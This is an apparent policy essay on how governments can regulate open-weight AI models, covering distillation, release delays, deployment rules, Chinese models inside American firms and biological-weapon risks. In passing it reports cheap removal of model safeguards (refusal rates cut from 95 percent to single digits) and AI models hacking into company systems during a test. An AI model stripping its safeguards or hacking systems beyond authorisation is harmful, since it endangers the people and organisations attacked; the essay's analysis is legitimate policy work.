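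A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued more broadly that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original." Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks this was true until early 2026 and cites the hacking ability of GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. Later models support him at least in part. On Moonshot's own hacking test, its score rose from 33 percent with K3 to 81 percent with K3.1 Pro, released about three months later, and Z.ai's models improved with practice. A foreign developer can apparently copy general skills through distillation and train the dangerous ones itself.

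### How many months does a national rule gain?

In the simplest case, a law stops developers in the leading country who are about to publish weights with a dangerous capability, and a developer abroad publishes weights with the same capability some months later. The law has delayed the capability's release by those months. A one-month delay might give a hospital time to update its most exposed computers, and a 12-month delay could give it time to replace some of them. If the foreign developer publishes first, there is no delay, and the law only changes which model criminals download.

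Recent estimates put the gap between open and closed models at three months to most of a year, but this is only a rough guide to L. It shows how long foreign developers took to catch up while American developers kept working and they could learn from that work. The leading American developers also mostly keep their best weights private, so a law stopping them wouldn't prevent an imminent open release.

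The table uses invented dates to show how much this matters. The home developer can finish its model in January. A foreign developer that works independently can publish its own in June. One that depends on learning from the home model can also publish in June if that model exists, but not until the following January if it doesn't.

| Without the law, the home developer would have | The foreign developer | Open weights appear without the law | Open weights appear with the law | Delay |
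|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published the weights | Works independently | January | June | 5 months |
| Published the weights | Learns from the home model | January | Following January | 12 months |
| Kept the model on its servers | Works independently | June | June | None |
| Kept the model on its servers | Learns from the home model | June | Following January | 7 months |

If the home developer would have kept its weights private, halting its training would delay open weights only to the extent that foreign developers depend on its models. This half of the table is the more realistic one for American law. How much foreign developers depend on American models is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee believes much of China's apparent progress comes from American models, which would put the delay nearer seven months. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 suggests a shorter delay for hacking, because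 a model can practice in controlled environments without another model's answers. Both the committee and Z.ai have an interest in the answer they give.

The same table also applies to a law that bans distillation but lets American training continue. If the law worked perfectly, it would move a foreign developer that depends on distillation from June to the following January. That is the same seven-month delay, without giving up the American model. But the law would need to catch nearly every sale of conversations, and a single foreign developer that didn't need those conversations would undo the delay.

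### Is a delay worth having?

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before criminals get something similar. The clearest case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, so the head start lasted between four and five months.

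The value of that time depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose they fix 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws each month. If the criminals' model arrives after five months, half are still open. A two-month delay leaves 8,000 open, and a ten-month delay leaves none, apart from flaws that nobody had found. Each month matters equally in this example, but in practice the first months may matter most if defenders fix the worst flaws first.

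A ban on training might have produced a worse result. Anthropic built Mythos Preview, a dangerous model, and restricted who could use it. If American law had stopped the training instead, defenders could not have used the model to search for vulnerabilities, and GLM-5.3 might still have arrived at about the same time. A training limit delays attackers' and defenders' tools together, so it helps most where defenders have other ways to prepare.

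Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The company's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The critic seems right about hospitals, though a company with a good security team may be in a situation closer to Hugging Face's.

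Some evidence also suggests that the danger is smaller than it looks on tests. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 for Mythos Preview. Yet by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The evidence is weak either way, because victims often don't know which tools an attacker used, and a month is a short time to plan and discover a serious break-in. The head start may also have prevented some attacks.

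A delay of a few months probably helps less in biology than in software, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take much longer than repairing code. The delay would have to last years, so controlling data at its source looks more promising than racing to prepare defenses before the next open release.

A national rule can also be the start of an international agreement. A government with a working rule can offer others a definition, a test and some experience, and is better placed to ask them to hold back than one that lets its own companies publish anything. Moonshot filtered its data and Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks, which shows some willingness among Chinese developers to restrain themselves. Filtering also takes little computing power and does little harm to a model's general ability, which should make it easier to agree on than a limit on compute.

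The political prospects are less encouraging. The House committees recommend setting durable rules and working with allies, but an agreement among American allies would leave out the country whose companies publish the most-used open weights. In the example with 15 developers, an agreement that covered all but two still left a 19 percent chance of a release each year, even assuming every signatory complied.

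Inspectors could check some promises without seeing the training data. If developers agreed to filter material on biological threats out of that data, an inspector could fine-tune a published model on the filtered subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and see how quickly it learned them. But a violation can't be undone once the weights are public. An agreement would have to give inspectors the model before its release, and Chinese and American developers would have to trust them with it.

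## Can rules on deployment do what rules on training cannot?

Inspecting Chinese and American models before release would take an agreement that doesn't exist. Without one, a government can still regulate how people at home use the finished models, even if it doesn't regulate foreign training. Norland could drop its training ban and forbid only the unauthorised imitation of a real person's voice. Residents could then keep the foreign speech model on their laptops and continue using it to read articles aloud.

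### The argument for regulating use

The case for regulating deployment rests on the premise that most harm arises when somebody uses a model, as when a scammer uses a voice model to pose as a bank employee. A ban on impersonation leaves harmless uses alone, while a ban on training would also stop a company that only wanted to make audiobooks. The premise fits fraud, bad medical advice and unfair hiring decisions well, but it doesn't fit wrongs completed before the model existed, such as copying people's voices without their consent to train it.

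A rule on customers also misses harm that models do while running inside the company that made them. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026 included one that OpenAI had not released. Such a rule would not have applied to that model.

The argument also depends on use happening where the regulator has authority. Norland's police can arrest an impersonator in Norland's capital, wherever the software came from, but they can do much less about one who calls from another country. An attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was abroad, a Korean law on the use of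 AI would have been about as hard to enforce as a Korean law on DeepSeek's training.

The last premise is that the rule applies to every model, whatever its origin. A ban on imitation covers both Norland's own speech models and foreign ones, so it doesn't put domestic companies at a disadvantage, and nobody has to find out which recordings a developer used. This is probably the argument's greatest strength. But many actual restrictions on foreign models depend on where the model comes from, so regulators still have to trace its origin.

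### Blocking DeepSeek's app in Italy

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores when the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In February, after South Korea's privacy regulator raised concerns, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of the app there until April. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent users' data to China.

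Throughout this, anyone in Rome or Seoul could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model from Hugging Face. That is hardly a failure for a privacy regulator, since a copy running on a laptop in Turin sends nothing to China. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), American congressional investigators similarly thought that running Chinese models on servers in the United States substantially reduced the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

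Removing the app would have achieved much less if Italy had wanted to keep Beijing's account of Taiwan away from Italians, because they could still have used the downloadable model. The result might even have been worse, since Colville and colleagues found the downloadable version of Kimi more partisan than the website's chatbot.

### Who can a government reach?

App stores are easy to regulate because two companies run nearly all of the phone market outside China. Developers also reach users through other companies, and the table shows what a government can require of each.

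| Who | What a government can require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Remove an app | Websites and downloaded weights |
| Model repositories, such as Hugging Face | Delete a model's page | Existing copies and repositories abroad |
| Cloud hosts | Stop offering a model, or watch for abuse | Machines that users own and hosts abroad |
| Businesses and public bodies | Avoid a model, or record where they use it | Models hidden inside products they buy |
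| Private individuals | Answer for harmful use afterwards | Most use that nobody reports |

Cloud hosts matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery. They can be downloaded in about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but most users will have to rent access to machines that can run them. Moonshot's own licence relies on this dependence on hosts. It lets anyone download, run and fine-tune the model but requires a separate agreement from high-revenue companies that resell access to it. If Moonshot can identify those companies, a government presumably can too.

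A rule on hosts does not reach a small model running on a laptop, but a regulator can still find some private users through their victims. This works when someone uses a cloned voice to empty a victim's bank account, but it works poorly for a false product review or a forged school essay, because the victim may never notice.

### Government machines and government contracts

Public bodies are the easiest users to regulate because the government employs their staff or pays their suppliers. In February 2025 Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from official devices, and Taiwan told its government departments not to use them. Agencies can enforce a ban like this themselves because their technicians control what can be installed on work laptops. The ban doesn't apply to officials' personal phones.

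Procurement rules can go further, but a rule about sellers may not cover open weights at all. In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies to 188 firms, including Alibaba and Baidu, and barred them from direct defence contracts starting 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened legal action. But a defence contractor doesn't need a contract with Alibaba to run its Qwen models, because it can download the weights for free.

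Two proposals in Congress would restrict government use of the models themselves. According to Zhou, writing in October 2026, a section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit the purchase or use of models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and of models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (storing the weights less precisely so the model fits on smaller machines). The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would apply to every federal agency and to software built on restricted models, so an American company could lose its government customers by building its product on Qwen. Neither proposal was law in mid-October.

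The drafters included derivatives because a company could otherwise rename a Chinese model and sell it as its own. But "substantially derived" is hard to define for distillation. Suppose an American company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens of web text, then fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of answers from DeepSeek. Those answers make up only 0.0005 percent of the training text, but they might shape much of how the model reasons or replies. A court would allow the model if it counted tokens, but might not if it looked at the model's behaviour. Enforcing this deployment rule would therefore require investigating what went into the training, which regulating use was supposed to avoid.

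### Three American companies

Most use of open weights happens in private companies, and governments know little about it. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a joint investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They had begun in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and added DoorDash later. All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff.

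Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one model handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for the models. DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It hadn't paid their developers either. An official who looked for Chinese AI in company accounts would therefore find neither company's use of it.

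IANS reported that Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. This became public only when an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a bank that had banned Chinese models could easily have used one unknowingly under an American name.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the chairmen called the three companies examples, not a complete list. In the roughly 20 pages of the report that the site's writers read, the chairmen didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Three cases can't show how common the use of Chinese AI is, but they are good evidence that it is hard to detect, since the committees needed seven months and the companies' cooperation to learn this much.

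The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later spent $5 billion on replacing it. DoorDash's evidence supports only part of the comparison. The company would need up to six months to replace one model inside a larger system, but it could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. Replacing a model therefore looks much easier than replacing a transmitter, though finding every copy may be harder.

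Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the chairmen want the federal government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, test them systematically, and support American open-weight models. They also propose an "AI bill of materials," a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. The restrictions on contract work and critical infrastructure would be fairly enforceable because they apply to users the government can already identify. They probably wouldn't affect Airbnb's guest assistant, which involves neither.

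A bill of materials could do more for ordinary buyers. A hospital could ask for one before signing a contract and reject the product if its maker refused. Buyers would still have to rely on suppliers to be honest, at least until testers could reliably recognise a disguised model.

### Llama in a Chinese military laboratory

Developers can also restrict use through their licences, as Tencent did when it excluded Europe. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military uses, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions about operations.

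Meta called ChatBIT's use of Llama unauthorised, but it couldn't retrieve the file, and a Chinese court was very unlikely to enforce an American company's licence against the Chinese army. A few days later Meta began to allow American government agencies and defence contractors to use Llama for national security work. Its earlier ban on such work had constrained customers who respected the licence, such as American contractors, but had not stopped ChatBIT.

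The episode is weak evidence that open weights strengthened China's army, since the model was small and already old, and the researchers' paper doesn't establish that anyone in the field used the tool. By 2026 the army had better domestic models, which made Llama's licence even less relevant. According to IANS, the House investigators found a July tender for a military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek, and a separate project to run models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

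### Washington's dispute over open weights in 2026

The dispute in the summer of 2026 was mostly about deployment rules, because American officials had no authority over how Chinese companies trained their models. It began when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported growing support in the Trump administration for restricting Chinese models, and described measures that officials had considered and dropped in 2025.

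One option was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. Axios' source said this would effectively cut off American access to their models. ComplexDiscovery says a listing would mainly affect exports to the company, and Z.ai's record supports this. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, but it still published GLM-5.3's weights in August for anyone to download.

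Officials had also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The order would have targeted the companies a government can reach most easily. But nobody can guarantee that a model with trillions of weights is secure, so cautious hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models altogether. The other ideas were a security advisory discouraging the use of Chinese AI and rules under the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains.

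The government also held back on a related decision. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration waited to avoid friction with Beijing.

On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They warned against premature restrictions that would stifle competition or push innovation abroad, and argued that defenders need capable models they can run themselves. They conceded that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The letter had 25 signatories at first and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed, although they sell mostly closed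 models. So did DoorDash, which was running 25 families of Chinese models.

Most signatories had something to gain. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia profits from every extra model that needs its chips. Companies that sell access to closed models had the opposite interest, and White House AI adviser David Sacks accused the two leading ones of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

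Anthropic did not sign. In a company post on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the people planning them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic would benefit from action against distillation, but his point about the ban is sound, because a ban would do little to stop people who are already willing to break more serious laws.

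Moonshot published K3's weights on the same day. Any later American restriction could have changed who used the model openly, but not who had it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* had already warned that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

A White House executive order of 2 June created a voluntary programme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release, and ruled out compulsory licensing. In early August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the framework for these reviews would leave out open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also expressly avoids restricting open models after their release.

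It is a little strange that the government reviews models their developers could still update or withdraw but exempts open models, which nobody can update or withdraw. A consultant told Axios that a voluntary framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open models. Officials left restrictions on the use of Chinese models to separate negotiations. By mid-October the government hadn't broadly banned Chinese models from the commercial market, so the bills on federal purchases were the most concrete restrictions under discussion.

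Chinese export restrictions could affect American users more than any of these measures. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering restrictions on exports of Chinese AI technology, including open weights. If Beijing adopted them, Americans could lose access to new Chinese models even if the United States passed no law, though they would keep the copies they already have.

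### Why not leave developers alone?

Supporters of input rules argue that a few developers are easier to supervise than millions of users. Suppose a million Norlanders have the foreign speech model and 100 of them use it for fraud. Under the ban on imitation, the police have to find those 100, mostly after victims complain. If a fraudster earns €2,000 from each successful call and the police solve one call in 100, a fine would have to reach about €200,000 to make the crime unprofitable, and few fraudsters could pay it. A much smaller penalty would deter a developer with an office, customers and a reputation.

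That helps Norland only if the developer is in Norland or wants to sell there, and the AI Act's supply duties depend on the same condition. Most countries have no major developer to supervise. The United States has several, but Sacks objects to close supervision even there. Fortune (2026) reported his argument that an agency for approving models would create long queues and handicap American companies against China, which wouldn't adopt the same constraints. Amodei accepts that compulsory testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has the same interest in preventing them.

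A government that regulates deployment can sometimes supervise the few large hosts, and the few companies that put AI into hospitals and banks, instead of millions of users. For a model as big as K3, supervising hosts at home may be easier than supervising a laboratory in Beijing. The advantage of supervising developers is clearest for small models, which anyone can run without a host.

Another argument for input rules is that release cannot be undone. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the House chairmen, somebody spent about $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, quoted a researcher who said that removing the safeguards from the largest Llama 2 model had cost around $200. The price has risen, but many people could still afford it, so a law requiring open models to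 refuse dangerous requests would mostly affect people who don't make them.

This is a strong argument for acting before release, but that need not mean restricting training. A government can let a company train a model but forbid it to publish the weights, which is a deployment rule. Anthropic chose a similar restriction for Mythos Preview, giving the model only to selected defenders. A ban on publication keeps the model available for defence and can be based on what testers find, whereas a ban on training must rely on predictions. But a publication ban fails if somebody steals the weights or if the model does damage during the developer's own tests. For models capable of such damage, restricting training may be the only measure that comes early enough. Both bans apply only to developers at home and leave foreign publishers free.

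Supporters of input rules also object that taking data without consent is a wrong that rules on use don't repair. Even if Norland banned every harmful imitation, a woman whose customer-service calls were used to train a speech model would still not have agreed to the training. One reply is to charge companies that use such models and pay the money to people whose data the developers took. That might compensate her, but she might have refused permission at any price, and Norland would first have to learn whose recordings were in the data. If developers kept no record of that, Norland could only divide the money by formula.

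The objection therefore seems right, within limits. A country that cares about consent needs a rule on taking data, which a rule on use can't replace. But a Norland rule on taking data would not have stopped a foreign company from scraping her calls.

### A novel and a pathogen

Suppose a developer abroad trains an open-weight model on 100,000 books without permission, including the Munich novelist's. A German rule on training doesn't govern the copying. A rule on use could make companies in Germany liable when the model's answers reproduce recognisable passages, wherever the training took place. If the model can be made to reproduce passages from 200 of the books, that rule gives their authors grounds to sue. It doesn't help the writers of the other 99,800 books, which the developer also copied.

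The rule on use would also shift the cost to companies that know little about the model. Cooley notes that lawsuits over training generally involve developers rather than the businesses that deploy their models, and that businesses running open weights themselves may have no developer to reimburse them for infringing outputs. A company in Munich could ask a host to block long passages from published books, and a host with many customers could spread the cost of the filter. The filter would protect the novelist's sentences from being copied, but neither it nor a training rule limited to Germany would protect her sales from a similar machine-written novel.

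In the copyright case, Germany can sensibly have both rules, because they protect different things and each is useful even if the other fails. A training rule gives authors control over what developers in Germany take, and each developer who obeys it protects some authors. A use rule covers copying by a foreign model when Germans read its output.

In the weapons case, partial success is worth much less. Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model that can guide someone with modest training through making a dangerous virus. A ban on using AI to do this would add little, because countries already forbid making biological weapons and an extra criminal charge won't deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people. Hosts could report suspicious requests, which might catch a careless plotter, but a careful one would use a private copy of the model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly expects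 sophisticated actors to get around limits on access to open models.

Punishment also comes too late here. Amodei warned in the Anthropic post that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A court can order a company to stop and pay damages in the novelist's case, but there is no comparable remedy after an outbreak.

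Training rules look better than deployment rules in the weapons case because they act before the capability exists, but only if the developers who matter follow them. A national training rule may delay the capability by a few months, as calculated earlier, and controlling the most dangerous pathogen data at its source may delay it longer.

Someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it, and many people would order the DNA from a company. A government could also require those companies to check orders against known pathogens and verify who the customer is. ComplexDiscovery describes a Stanford-led policy brief from 2023 that favoured controls at downstream choke points of this general kind over blanket restrictions on open models. Such a rule works the same way whether the plotter used Kimi, Claude or a textbook, and it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. But a plotter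 could get around it by using a supplier in a country without the rule, a laboratory that can make its own DNA, or a model good enough to design a sequence that the check doesn't recognise.
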